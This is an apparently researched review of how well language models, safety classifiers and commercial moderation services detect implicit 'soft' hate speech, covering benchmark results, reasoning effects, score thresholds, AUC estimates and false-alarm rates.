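A model that works through a text before answering may infer the conclusion that the text leaves unstated. Su and colleagues note this behaviour in one model they tested, GPT-OSS-20B, which detected 48.9% of the base items, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B detected 73.5%. They take this as a sign that general step-by-step reasoning isn't enough to detect soft hate speech. The result supports that reading, because GPT-OSS-20B often reasoned and still missed about half of the base items. But it doesn't show whether reasoning helped, because we don't know how many items GPT-OSS-20B would have flagged without it.

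The two models differ in much more than reasoning. Different companies built them, using different training data and different standards for what to flag. GPT-OSS-20B was already 19 points behind on the hard posts, which don't require the model to complete an argument. Gemma may also flag more posts of every kind. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (Patel, Mehta and Blackburn, 2025) tested two larger Gemma 3 models and found that they caught most antisemitic tweets but raised so many false alarms that the paper leaves them out of most of its analysis.

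Models also differ in how much safety training they have had. Selvaganapathy and Nasim, in *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, found that models with heavy safety training reached 69.0% accuracy on explicit and implicit hate, while those with little reached 64.1%. GPT-5-mini, which OpenAI also designed to reason, had the highest detection rate of the six on the veiled tier. Someone who compared only GPT-5-mini with Llama-3.2-3B would conclude that reasoning helps.

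To isolate the effect of reasoning, researchers need to run the same model with reasoning switched on and off. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) does this with five models, though on moral questions rather than hate speech. Qwen3 models can have such a switch, according to *SafeRBench* (2025), so researchers could run the same test on the soft items and their harmless counterparts.

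The result is hard to predict from related tasks. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026), reasoning didn't help any of the tested models recognise attempts to manipulate a chatbot, although they were allowed only a small amount of reasoning. In SafeRBench, reasoning made the answers of mid-sized Qwen3 models safer but those of the smallest and largest models less safe.

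Asking a model in the prompt to think step by step is a rougher version of the same test, since only the instruction changes. Kim and Lee (2025) found no benefit in *Selective Demonstration Retrieval for Improved Implicit Hate Speech Detection*. They measured F1, which accounts for both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. On Latent Hatred, the small model Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.4 with step-by-step reasoning and 43.9 with a plain question. Rewriting the question as a fill-in-the-blank sentence had a much larger effect, raising F1 to 65.7, though accuracy fell from 69.0% to 64.9%.

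Kim and Lee got their best score, 72.7, by adding eight labelled posts similar to the one under review. These came from the training part of the same corpus, so they also showed the model what that corpus's annotators count as hateful. One remaining error suggests why this is useful. The annotators had labelled the post "I have even less sympathy for [group] now" hateful, but the model described it as a personal opinion that promoted no discrimination. The model interpreted the remark well enough but applied a different rule from the annotators, so more inference would not fix the error.

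Patel and colleagues had mixed results with plain step-by-step prompts and better ones when they specified the steps. They used 11,315 tweets about Jews and Israel, 17% of them antisemitic, and gave the models a published definition of antisemitism with examples. Their guided prompt asked the model to go through five steps:

1. Break the post down to see how it is written.
2. Look for sarcasm, criticism, coded language, quotation and news reporting.
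3. Decide whether the writer is promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it.
4. Compare the post with the definition.
5. Judge whether the writer's stance towards Jewish people is favourable.

The guided prompt beat plain step-by-step reasoning for every model in the main comparison. For Llama-3.1-70B, the best model, F1 (scored from 0 to 1) rose from 0.57 to 0.66, while "let's think step by step" did no better than giving the definition without asking the model to reason. QwQ-32B, a model built for reasoning, only matched the smaller Mistral-24B, at 0.58.

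Patel and colleagues then removed one step at a time. The second, third and fifth steps helped every model, but most models might have done better without the comparison with the definition. The useful steps concern what the writer is doing and the writer's attitude, and the question about stance comes close to asking for the standpoint. But the guided prompt doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because it also tells the model what to look for.

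The clearest gains are in *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* by Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak (2026). They ran Gemini-2.5-Flash on 600 human-labelled ToxiGen sentences, 100 for each of six groups, and counted both the hate speech it missed and the harmless sentences it wrongly flagged.

| Method | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
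| Plain question | 42.2% | 2.3% |
| Question with examples | 51.3% | 3.5% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 59.3% | 4.5% |
| Moderator with community agents | 75.0% | 3.1% |

When asked to reason step by step, Gemini-2.5-Flash caught 17 more of every hundred hateful sentences than it did with the plain question, and wrongly flagged about two more of every hundred harmless ones. That is a good trade-off on this test set, which has fairly similar numbers of hateful and harmless sentences, but less good on a platform where most posts are harmless. The model can also reason without being told to, so it may have done some reasoning with the plain question too. The result may differ from Kim and Lee's because this model is more capable, or because ToxiGen sentences need less context than tweets.

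One copy of the model acts as moderator and judges the sentence first. If it is unsure, it consults a community agent, another copy that represents the targeted group and has a profile built from Wikipedia articles about that group. The moderator then makes the final decision.

Gajewska and colleagues also ran the moderator without the agents, and it detected only about 35% of the hateful sentences and none of those about LGBTQ people. The plain question had caught 43% of the hateful sentences about LGBTQ people, so something in the moderator's set-up seems to have made it worse, perhaps counting sentences it was unsure about as harmless. Step-by-step reasoning is therefore the fairer baseline, and the full system beat it by 16 points with slightly fewer false alarms. But the moderator was also told which group each sentence targeted, and working that out is a large part of the task on SoftHateBench's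 veiled tier.

Wang and colleagues tested another way to organise the reasoning, called DuPL, which picks out parts of a comment that might be hateful and has the model debate each one before reaching a verdict. On SBIC, accuracy rose from 75.4% with plain GPT-4 to 79.6% with GPT-4 using DuPL. On Latent Hatred, accuracy rose only from 64.5% to 66.9%, while F1 rose from 66.1 to 74.0, which suggests that DuPL mostly flagged more comments, including harmless ones. Another method, which guides the model with explanations, lowered accuracy by about nine points on both datasets.

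The debates are also slow. DuPL averaged 2.47 language-model calls per comment and took 6.4 seconds for each comment from SBIC, so a platform could hardly use it on every post. Both methods look for hostility in a comment's parts, but each part of a calm argument may be acceptable on its own.

Of the examples in these studies, the sentences that the community agents missed come closest to soft hate speech. One was a remark that most of the people selling snacks and cleaning up at the cinema are [group]. Another was a remark that women already have the vote, with a question about what they were still fighting for. Gajewska and colleagues explain that the system took both as statements of fact. Each leaves the reader to draw a conclusion, which in the second case is that women have nothing left to demand.

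## Safety models, commercial moderation services and the choice of threshold

The three safety models that Su and colleagues tested were worse on average than general-purpose language models at finding soft hate speech on every tier, even though developers train safety models specifically to recognise harmful content.

| Safety model | Hard | Base | Coded-group | Veiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma-2B | 82.2% | 61.1% | 37.0% | 10.7% |
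| LlamaGuard3-1B | 71.2% | 16.5% | 5.2% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 57.9% | 27.7% | 70.8% | 42.1% |
| Average of the three | 70.4% | 35.1% | 37.7% | 17.8% |
| Average of the six general-purpose models | 89.8% | 61.0% | 41.3% | 30.1% |

Llama Guard flagged only about 30 of the 4,745 veiled texts. ShieldGemma did as well as the average general-purpose model on the base tier, but lost 24 points when a hint replaced the group's name and another 26 on the veiled tier. Its results also varied oddly between groups. It flagged 92% of the hard posts about gay and lesbian people but only 42% of those about women, compared with 54% of the base items about women.

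The most informative comparison is between Qwen3Guard-4B and the general-purpose Qwen3-4B, because they are the same size and closely related. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3Guard's developers made it by training Qwen3 models further on about 1.19 million labelled examples. Yet Qwen3-4B's detection rate was 36 points higher on the hard posts and 45 points higher on the base items, so a lack of underlying ability is unlikely to explain Qwen3Guard-4B's lower rates.

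The instructions probably explain part of the difference between the safety models and the general-purpose models. Su and colleagues prompted the general-purpose models to flag advocacy of exclusion but gave the safety models each text without that prompt, so the safety models had to apply the rules they had learned in training. Their developers also built them mainly to screen conversations with AI assistants, where a typical harmful message asks for something dangerous, whereas a comment about crime in a town doesn't ask for anything.

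### Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label

Qwen3Guard's result on the coded-group tier is hard to explain. Its detection rate rose from 27.7% to 70.8% when a hint replaced the group's name, although the human annotators found hostility in fewer of the coded-group items than the base items.

One possible cause is that Qwen3Guard has three verdicts: safe, unsafe and controversial. Its developers define content as controversial when its harmfulness depends on the context or on an application's rules. To find examples for training, they made stricter and looser versions of the model by varying the mix of safe and unsafe training examples. They labelled a text controversial when these versions disagreed, so the label covers borderline texts.

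The operator decides how to treat that band. Strict mode counts controversial texts as unsafe, and loose mode counts them as safe. Mozilla.ai's page *qwen3 guard* explains that this is a single setting in its software for running safety models. The choice makes a large difference to the 4B model's F1 in the technical report. On one general safety test, F1 was 90.8 in strict mode and 76.3 in loose mode. On another, it was 68.3 in strict mode and 80.7 in loose mode.

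Su and colleagues don't say which mode they used. In strict mode, a hint would only have to move a text from safe to controversial to count as a detection, so a small change in the model's output could produce a large rise in detections. But the model would also have labelled 42% of the hard posts safe, which would be surprising because most of the 11 detectors had flagged them. In loose mode, the model may have labelled many of those posts controversial, which would make the hard result easier to explain. The coded-group result would be harder to explain, because the hints would have had to change the label to unsafe for at least 43% of the texts.

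The label alone can't explain the rise unless Su and colleagues scored the tiers differently, and there is no evidence that they did. Something about the coded-group texts must have changed the verdicts. Qwen3Guard also did better on the veiled tier than on the base tier, and neither the veiled nor the coded-group texts name the group. A vague phrase such as "of that faith" may resemble insinuation, while the group's ordinary name may make the same sentence resemble a news report.

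If so, the model might also flag harmless texts that refer to a group vaguely. Putting the same hints into harmless texts would test this, and counts of the three verdicts on each tier would show how much the label contributed. Until someone reports both results, the 70.8% is weak evidence that Qwen3Guard recognises coded hostility. The average detection rate on the coded-group tier is 32.9% with Qwen3Guard included and 29.5% for the other 11 systems.

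### Larger and newer safety models

All three models are small, with one to four billion parameters. Su and colleagues used the larger Llama Guard 8B to help select the hard posts, but don't report its results on the soft ones. The evidence on larger models therefore comes from other kinds of text.

Larger safety models do little or no better than smaller ones on general safety tests. The Qwen team compared average F1 on seven sets of English prompts. ShieldGemma scored 70.4 with 9 billion parameters and 70.0 with 27 billion. Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion, scored 79.4, while the newer Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion, scored 75.9. Qwen3Guard improved from 88.1 to 90.0 between its smallest and largest versions, and its averages use whichever mode did better on each test. Many of the prompts are requests for dangerous help, so the scores are weak evidence of how well these models handle arguments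 against a group.

*Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025) found that safety models, including Llama Guard 3 8B, detect hateful and toxic text accurately but are weak at detecting stereotypes about groups. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier research in which ShieldGemma and Llama Guard often classified metaphorical hate speech as harmless. Both findings suggest that the weakness isn't confined to the smallest models or to SoftHateBench, though neither concerns calm arguments.

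*Evaluating Implicit Biases in LLM Reasoning through Logic Grid Puzzles* (2025) gave Llama Guard 4 12B puzzles designed to reveal stereotyped reasoning, together with another model's answers. Llama Guard flagged at most three of 504 in any run, all involving health conditions, and labelled them as defamation. Passing nearly all of them may have been correct, since a logic puzzle doesn't attack anyone, which makes the test less relevant to hostile argument.

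Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer AI Moderation*, tested moderators on a collection of ten human-labelled datasets. Macro-F1, where 1 is perfect, was 0.77 for OpenAI's moderation service, 0.74 for Llama Guard and 0.61 for ShieldGemma. These scores partly reflect the collection's labels, which count offensive language as unsafe even when it targets no group. One item labelled unsafe reads "Truth is ate yellow snow as a child", so a model that sensibly judges it safe is marked wrong.

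Their observation about ShieldGemma's scores, which estimate how likely a text is to break a stated safety rule, is more useful. The scores were reasonable when the prompt contained one rule, but when it contained several, the highest score was below 0.3 and some were close to zero. An operator who used the prompt with several rules and a threshold of 0.5 would flag nothing, even if the model still scored hateful texts higher than harmless ones.

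### Five commercial services

Hartmann and colleagues audited five services that platforms can buy or use for free: Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective API. They sent more than five million queries between March and August 2024, and ran the main comparison twice with consistent results. They used Civil Comments and HateXplain to test explicit hate speech, and SBIC and ToxiGen to test implicit hate speech.

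Each cell below gives the miss rate followed by the false-alarm rate.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% / 8% | 20% / 44% | 25% / 13% | 52% / 7% |
| Google | 2% / 58% | 4% / 77% | 22% / 50% | 36% / 39% |
| Microsoft | 28% / 20% | 10% / 61% | 42% / 32% | 64% / 16% |
| OpenAI | 26% / 17% | 9% / 41% | 53% / 9% | about 54% / 6% |
| Perspective | 21% / 3% | 21% / 42% | 55% / 22% | 75% / 1% |

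OpenAI's miss rate on ToxiGen is a correction. The audit prints 33.2%, which doesn't fit the other figures in the same row. When half of the texts are hateful, accuracy is 100% minus the average of the miss rate $m$ and the false-alarm rate. OpenAI's accuracy was 70.3% and its false-alarm rate 5.6%, so

$$0.703 = 1 - \frac{m + 0.056}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad m = 0.538$$

The audit's miss rate of 33.2% for OpenAI's service on ToxiGen is probably wrong, although it appears in two places. It would have given an accuracy of 80.6%. The ToxiGen rows for the other four services all satisfy the formula, and OpenAI's published F1 also fits a miss rate of about 54% much better. With that correction, OpenAI's service is about level with Amazon's on ToxiGen at the thresholds used.

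On average, the services missed 17% of the hateful texts in Civil Comments, 13% in HateXplain, 40% in SBIC and 56% in ToxiGen. Some of these misses may have been correct decisions. Two of the auditors reviewed 1,086 misses from ToxiGen and HateXplain. Depending on the service, they saw no hate in 19% to 30% of them or were unsure how to classify them.

The services flagged a smaller share of texts in ToxiGen than in HateXplain, whether hateful or harmless. They wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless texts in ToxiGen, compared with 53% in HateXplain. The corpora differ in many ways, but ToxiGen's cleaner wording may have lowered the scores of both kinds of text while the threshold stayed the same.

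### Group names as a cue

Hartmann and colleagues also measured how much the services depend on words that name a group. They compared scores for about 35,000 pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they named a minority or a majority group. Naming the minority usually raised the score, most consistently for LGBTQIA+ people. "Gay" raised it by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, while "LGBTQ+" raised it by only 0.05. Terms for Latino people mostly lowered it. OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall.

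The auditors then analysed the errors with SHAP, a method that hides words in turn and estimates how much each contributed to the score. Group names were among the words that contributed most to false alarms, making up 26 of the top 50 for Google's service on ToxiGen. The service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

Training data could easily produce this tendency, as it could with insulting words. Of the HateXplain sentences that contained a neutral name for one of the minorities, annotators had labelled 85% as hate speech.

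Positive words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" had the opposite effect, helping to push hateful sentences below the threshold. This could be a problem for soft hate speech, since an argument about safety or family values naturally contains positive words.

Moderation services differ in how much they depend on names. Fasching and Lelkes gave seven moderation systems positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan. Mistral's moderation service scored them above 0.99, which shows that a name can outweigh everything else in a sentence. OpenAI's newer service gave them an average of 0.03.

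Su and colleagues did not run any of the five audited services on SoftHateBench. A service that relies on group names might flag some base items because of the name rather than the argument, then miss them in the coded-group tier, which removes the name but keeps the argument. HateRoBERTa and ShieldGemma both show that pattern. Such a service might also flag honest reporting about the same groups.

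### What has happened to the services since

Hartmann and colleagues describe their results as a snapshot, and two of the five services have since changed a great deal. OpenAI has deprecated its text-moderation model in favour of the newer omni-moderation. Becker and colleagues compared the two on hateful and harmless texts written by language models, and both had an F1 of 0.838. Attempts to disguise hateful texts by rewording them succeeded about five percentage points less often against the new model. It therefore looks slightly harder to evade, but these results give little sign that it is much better at detecting hate in general. Neither result measures performance on implicit hate separately.

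Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day, after which nobody will be able to repeat the audit on it. The audit's results for Perspective are still useful because the service returns a score for every text, which makes it possible to study the effect of the threshold.

### A threshold set for open abuse

A detector that relies on insulting words, or fails to infer what an argument leaves unstated, misses the hostility in a calm text. A third explanation for the drop is that the detector picks up some hostility and raises the score slightly, but not enough to reach the threshold, which the operator has set for open abuse that scores much higher.

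Thresholds vary enough for this to matter. Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the verdicts that OpenAI's service flags text at a score of about 0.40 and Mistral's at about 0.63. The experiment that Becker and colleagues repeated had mismatched thresholds of 0.055 and 0.37 for the same OpenAI model. These numbers aren't comparable between services, because a score of 0.4 may mean something different in each.

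Testing the explanation requires a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold. The usual one is the *area under the curve*, or AUC. The curve in question plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area beneath it equals the chance that a randomly chosen hateful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{hateful}} > s_{\text{harmless}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{hateful}} = s_{\text{harmless}})$$

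A detector that scores texts at random has an AUC of 50%, and one that gives every hateful text a higher score than every harmless text has an AUC of 100%.

On ToxiGen, Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful sentences and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones. Its underlying scores still separated the two kinds of sentence fairly well, with an AUC of 82.9%.

The published figures also show how much signal there was below the threshold. Imagine drawing one hateful and one harmless sentence at random. In $0.246 \times 0.988 = 24.3\%$ of such pairs, Perspective flags the hateful sentence and passes the harmless one, so the hateful one must have the higher score. In $0.754 \times 0.988 = 74.5\%$ of pairs, it passes both. Let $y$ be the chance that the hateful sentence has the higher score in those pairs. Pairs in which it flags both are too rare to matter much, so

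$$0.829 \approx 0.243 + 0.745\,y \qquad\text{and}\qquad y \approx 0.79$$

Among the sentences that Perspective did not flag, a hateful sentence therefore scored higher than a harmless one nearly 80% of the time. A detector that responded only to open abuse and scored everything else at random would have done so half the time.

This depends on the AUC being correct, and some of the audit's AUC figures look doubtful. Amazon's AUC on SBIC is 72.7%, which is too low given its error rates, unless harmless texts usually scored higher than hateful texts that received the same decision. Perspective's figures don't have this problem. Its AUC of 97.2% on Civil Comments is also within the 97% to 99% range that Jigsaw reports from its own tests, though Jigsaw also published the Civil Comments corpus.

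*HatePrototypes* (2025) provides similar evidence for a safety model, a one-billion-parameter Llama Guard. The paper classified each text by comparing the model's internal representation of it with prototypes, which are typical representations of hateful and harmless texts. This worked better than the model's own verdict in every setting tested, without retraining. The largest gain was on SBIC, where macro-F1 reached 70.3. Llama Guard's internal representations therefore contain information about hate that its safe-or-unsafe verdict doesn't use. But the prototypes come from labelled examples, so part of the gain may come from adopting the annotators' definition of hate.

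### What a lower threshold would recover

The AUC doesn't determine the detection rate at any particular threshold, because curves of different shapes can have the same area. A rough estimate is possible by assuming that the hateful and harmless scores each follow a bell curve after a suitable rescaling. Perspective's AUC and its known error rates then fix the relation between the detection rate $D$ and the false-alarm rate $F$:

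$$D = \Phi\left(1.253 + 0.86\,\Phi^{-1}(F)\right)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. The table applies the estimate to a hypothetical platform with 10,000 posts, of which 200 are hateful and resemble the hateful sentences in ToxiGen.

| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Hateful posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% (as audited) | 25% | 49 | 118 |
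| 5% | 44% | 87 | 490 |
| 10% | 56% | 112 | 980 |
| 20% | 70% | 140 | 1,960 |

Accepting a false-alarm rate of 10% would more than double the number of hateful posts caught, but it would produce about 14 more false alarms for each additional hateful post caught, which rules out automatic deletion. A lower threshold makes more sense for deciding which posts a human or a larger model should examine. Jigsaw, the developer of Perspective, advises against using it for fully automatic moderation.

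A threshold may also produce many wrong flags on texts about particular groups. Becker and colleagues set each detector's threshold to the value that gave the best overall F1. With this setting, Perspective correctly flagged 87 texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508, so about six in seven flags were wrong. One text the detectors wrongly flagged began "Gay people are awesome". Becker and colleagues attribute the problem to their choice of thresholds, because it didn't appear with the original thresholds. They also found that F1 falls quickly for both Perspective and omni-moderation as the threshold moves away from its best value, so an operator can't adjust it much without testing the result.

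### Why soft hate speech may be different

These estimates can't be applied directly to soft hate speech, because Hartmann and colleagues used only ToxiGen sentences on which all the human annotators agreed. This makes the labels more reliable but removes the ambiguous sentences, which are probably the hardest to rank. Soft hate speech includes many ambiguous texts, so an AUC measured on clear cases is likely to be too high for it.

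The harmless texts matter just as much. ToxiGen's hateful and harmless sentences often differ in what they assert about a group, so a detector can rank them fairly well by whether their words have good or bad associations. A calm argument for exclusion may share nearly all its words with an honest report on the same subject. In extreme cases, such as the two sentences about crime, the hostile and honest texts are identical. A detector given only the text must score them the same, so no threshold can separate them.

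SoftHateBench's main results can't show whether a lower threshold would help, because they are yes-or-no verdicts on hateful items, and calculating an AUC requires scores for both hateful and harmless items. Researchers could test this by scoring the soft items together with the matched harmless ones that Su and colleagues made, then calculating the AUC for each tier. This would be simple for systems that produce scores, including the encoders and ShieldGemma. For Llama Guard, they could use the probability that the model assigns to the word "unsafe". If the AUC were around 80% on the veiled tier, a lower threshold would catch much of the hostility that the systems miss. If it were close to 50%, a lower threshold would flag harmless texts as readily as hostile ones.

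## Counting false alarms alongside missed hostility

SoftHateBench's main test has no harmless items, so a program that flagged every text would score higher than all 12 systems Su and colleagues tested.

Some real models behave a little like that program. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) asked models whether to flag each of about 200 items from each of seven safety benchmarks. Roughly half of the items were harmful.

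| Model | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 8% | 27% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 85% | 54% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 19% | 10% | 86% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 54% | 10% | 68% |

On the harmful items, Llama-3.1-8B tied with Gemma-2-9B and comfortably beat gpt-5.4-mini, but it classified barely half of all items correctly. Hu always listed the option to flag first, so Llama's result may partly reflect a tendency to pick the first option. The benchmarks also cover dangerous requests and moral judgements, so these rates don't apply directly to arguments about a group.

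### The harmless items in SoftHateBench

For a separate, smaller comparison, Su and colleagues made harmless items from 500 randomly chosen hostile standpoints. They had DeepSeek-V3.1 write ten friendly alternatives to each, for example that [group] should be welcomed or protected rather than restricted. They then used a model that detects contradictions between sentences to discard the alternatives that contradicted the hostile standpoint outright, and kept the one that came closest to contradicting it from those left. The usual pipeline then worked backwards from this friendly standpoint to two visible sentences. A harmless counterpart to the calm comment about crime might read: "Groups that open businesses strengthen the community. [Group] open businesses in our town."

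Su and colleagues describe the resulting pairs as differing mainly in their conclusions. But neither text states its conclusion, and the pipeline writes new sentences to support the friendly conclusion. The harmless text therefore makes a different claim about [group], usually a favourable one. A system could separate the two by checking whether they describe [group] as good or bad, without inferring the unstated conclusion.

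They ran three models on this comparison and on two older test sets. Each cell gives accuracy and then macro-F1, both out of 100.

| Test set | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | 95.1 / 92.3 | 94.6 / 93.7 | 92.8 / 91.1 |
| Latent Hatred | 81.1 / 79.6 | 76.3 / 73.2 | 76.6 / 74.7 |
| SoftHateBench with harmless items | 72.6 / 71.1 | 62.3 / 56.0 | 55.1 / 44.1 |

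Su and colleagues point out that all three models did worst on SoftHateBench, but the accuracies aren't fully comparable because the test sets contain different shares of hateful text. HateCheck is 68.8% hateful, so a system that flagged everything would score 68.8%, beating three of the four systems that Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues originally tested in *HateCheck* (2020). About 62% of the Latent Hatred corpus is harmless, so a system that passed everything would score about 62%. On a test with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts, either strategy would score 50%, and GPT-OSS-20B did only five points better than that.

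### Working out the false alarms

Su and colleagues don't report false-alarm rates for this comparison, but their other figures make it possible to estimate them. Suppose that half of the items are harmless. Accuracy $A$ is then the average of the detection rate $D$ and the share of harmless items that the model correctly clears, $C$:

$$A = \frac{D + C}{2} \qquad\text{so}\qquad C = 2A - D$$

Suppose also that the hateful items come from the veiled tier, for which the main results give $D$.

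| Model | Accuracy | Veiled detection rate | Harmless items cleared | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 72.6% | 49.8% | 95.4% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 62.3% | 24.6% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 55.1% | 10.7% | 99.5% | 0.5% |

These false-alarm rates are an inference. Su and colleagues state neither which tier they used nor whether the two classes were balanced. But the macro-F1 scores provide a check, because the calculation above doesn't use them. With balanced classes, and with $D$ and $C$ written as fractions,

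$$\text{macro-F1} = \frac{D}{2 + D - C} + \frac{C}{2 + C - D}$$

The next table repeats the calculation for each soft tier and compares the result with the published score.

| Model | Published macro-F1 | If base | If coded-group | If veiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 71.1 | 72.6 | 71.0 | 71.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56.0 | 59.4 | Impossible | 56.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 44.1 | 54.9 | 51.7 | 44.1 |

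Only the veiled tier fits all three models, and the remaining difference of 0.1 could come from rounding. The coded-group tier can't fit DeepSeek-V3.1 because the model would have had to clear 106% of the harmless items.

These detection rates are closer to the rates for the whole tier than expected, since a random sample of 500 veiled items would normally give a rate a point or two away. Su and colleagues may have used the whole tier and given the two classes equal weight, but they describe making harmless items from only 500 standpoints. If there were 500 harmless items, GPT-5-mini wrongly flagged about 23, GPT-OSS-20B two or three, and DeepSeek-V3.1 none. Even a model that flags none of 500 could have an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 0.6%.

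If the inference is right, these models miss between half and nine tenths of the veiled hostility and rarely flag the harmless items. Misses would make up 92% of GPT-5-mini's errors and nearly all of the other two models' errors, so indiscriminate flagging would not explain the low scores.

The comparison leaves out the two models that flagged the most base items, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. Without their false-alarm rates, we cannot tell to what extent they recognise soft hate speech or just flag a lot of text.

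Su and colleagues also had people judge a balanced sample of 500 soft and harmless items. The majority vote matched the intended label 85.7% of the time, 13 points above GPT-5-mini's accuracy. But the annotators probably had easier items. In the other human evaluation, a majority of annotators found hostility in only 64% of the veiled texts. At that rate, the majority vote could be right at most 82% of the time on a sample split evenly between veiled and harmless texts, even with no false alarms.

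### Why these items may be easy to clear

Besides their favourable content, the pipeline probably made the harmless items easier to classify correctly. If Su and colleagues left the safety filter on, it removed friendly arguments that detectors tend to flag by mistake as well as hostile ones that they tend to catch, which would have lowered both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate.

Su and colleagues also don't say whether they gave the harmless texts the hints and disclaimers that the veiled texts have. If they didn't, a detector could tell the two kinds apart by style alone. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote all the harmless texts and then apparently judged every one of them harmless.

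GPT-OSS-20B seems to have been less lenient on HateCheck. If Su and colleagues used the full set, the model's accuracy and macro-F1 imply that it flagged about a fifth of the harmless sentences, compared with 0.5% on SoftHateBench. This estimate is less certain than the previous one, because GPT-5-mini's published HateCheck scores don't fit the full set. An accuracy of 95.1% on that set would mean a macro-F1 of at least 94, but the published figure is 92.3. One of the scores may be a misprint, or Su and colleagues may have used only some of the cases.

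### Over-flagging on other harmless texts

HateCheck has the most carefully designed harmless items of the older tests. Röttger and colleagues reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate, then wrote 11 kinds of harmless sentence that resemble hateful ones. They include:

- neutral and positive statements about a group
- negated hate, such as a statement that no member of [group] deserves to die
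- replies that quote hate speech in order to condemn it
- slurs that a community has reclaimed for its own use
- abuse of objects, individuals or groups such as professions

In late 2020, Perspective API wrongly flagged 46% of the positive statements and 84% of the replies that quoted hate. One of the BERT detectors wrongly flagged 78% of the positive statements.

Current models do far better. In September 2026, Wang and Song ran four of them on HateCheck for *Same Sentence, Different Construct* and found balanced accuracy between 95.3% and 96.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless items cleared. Many of the remaining false alarms involved reclaimed slurs or insults to individuals. One model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, also flagged 27 of the 173 replies that quoted hate to challenge it. Its explanations noted that the words were quoted but still treated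 them as objectionable.

These scores give little evidence of how well detectors handle arguments. HateCheck's sentences average about nine words, and Röttger and colleagues deliberately left out material, such as humour, where people disagree about what is hateful. They would probably have excluded a calm argument about [group] and crime, whether it was hostile or harmless.

The harmless posts in other corpora are messier, and models flag more of them. Zhang and colleagues tested older models on equal numbers of hateful and harmless posts. They published precision $P$, the share of flagged posts that were hateful, instead of false-alarm rates. With balanced classes, the false-alarm rate $F$ follows from precision and the detection rate:

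$$F = D\,\frac{1 - P}{P}$$

The table applies this to their plain yes-or-no question. Each cell gives the detection rate and then the false-alarm rate.

| Corpus | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Hatred | 63% / 20% | 83% / 61% |
| SBIC | 77% / 8% | 99% / 70% |
| ToxiGen | 95% / 0% | 91% / 9% |

Both models raised far fewer false alarms on ToxiGen. Zhang and colleagues attribute the over-flagging on the other two corpora to harmless posts that mention sensitive groups or topics. The format of the question also affects the results. When Mixtral had to choose between "A: Yes" and "B: No", it flagged every SBIC post, harmful or not, but only 16% of the hateful ToxiGen sentences and none of the harmless ones. Testing on either dataset alone would have given a misleading picture of how readily the model flags text.

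Some of the recorded false alarms may be correct detections. The tweets labeled harmless in Latent Hatred come from the accounts of hate groups, and the annotators may have overlooked hostility in some of them.

GPT-4o flagged fewer harmless comments when they contained no offensive words. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) took comments that people had labelled harmless in three datasets and asked GPT-4o whether each was toxic. It flagged 6% to 8% of the comments without offensive words and 36% to 73% of those with them. The higher rates are partly due to a mismatch of definitions, because a rude comment can be toxic without being hateful. When GPT-4o rated toxicity from 1 to 5 and only a 4 or 5 counted as a flag, the rate for comments without offensive words fell to between 1% and 3%.

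The same study found a link between false alarms and politics, and tested it by putting different introductions before 5,000 harmless comments. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 1.0% of them after a neutral introduction and 2.1% after one that attributed the comment to a Republican in a political discussion. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate rose from 5.6% to 6.6%. These effects are small, but the introductions must have caused them, because the comments didn't change. Harmless texts that resemble soft hate speech are mostly political, so this might affect them more than ordinary comments.

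The most useful comparison is for GPT-5-mini, because SoftHateBench also tested it. Becker and colleagues had it relabel an existing set of machine-written texts that people had judged. It labeled 748 of about 4,200 harmless texts (18%) as hateful, four times the rate inferred from SoftHateBench. This isn't a clean comparison either, because the prompts differed and some of the texts were incoherent or full of profanity. But it shows that GPT-5-mini's false-alarm rate depends heavily on the harmless texts and the instructions it gets.

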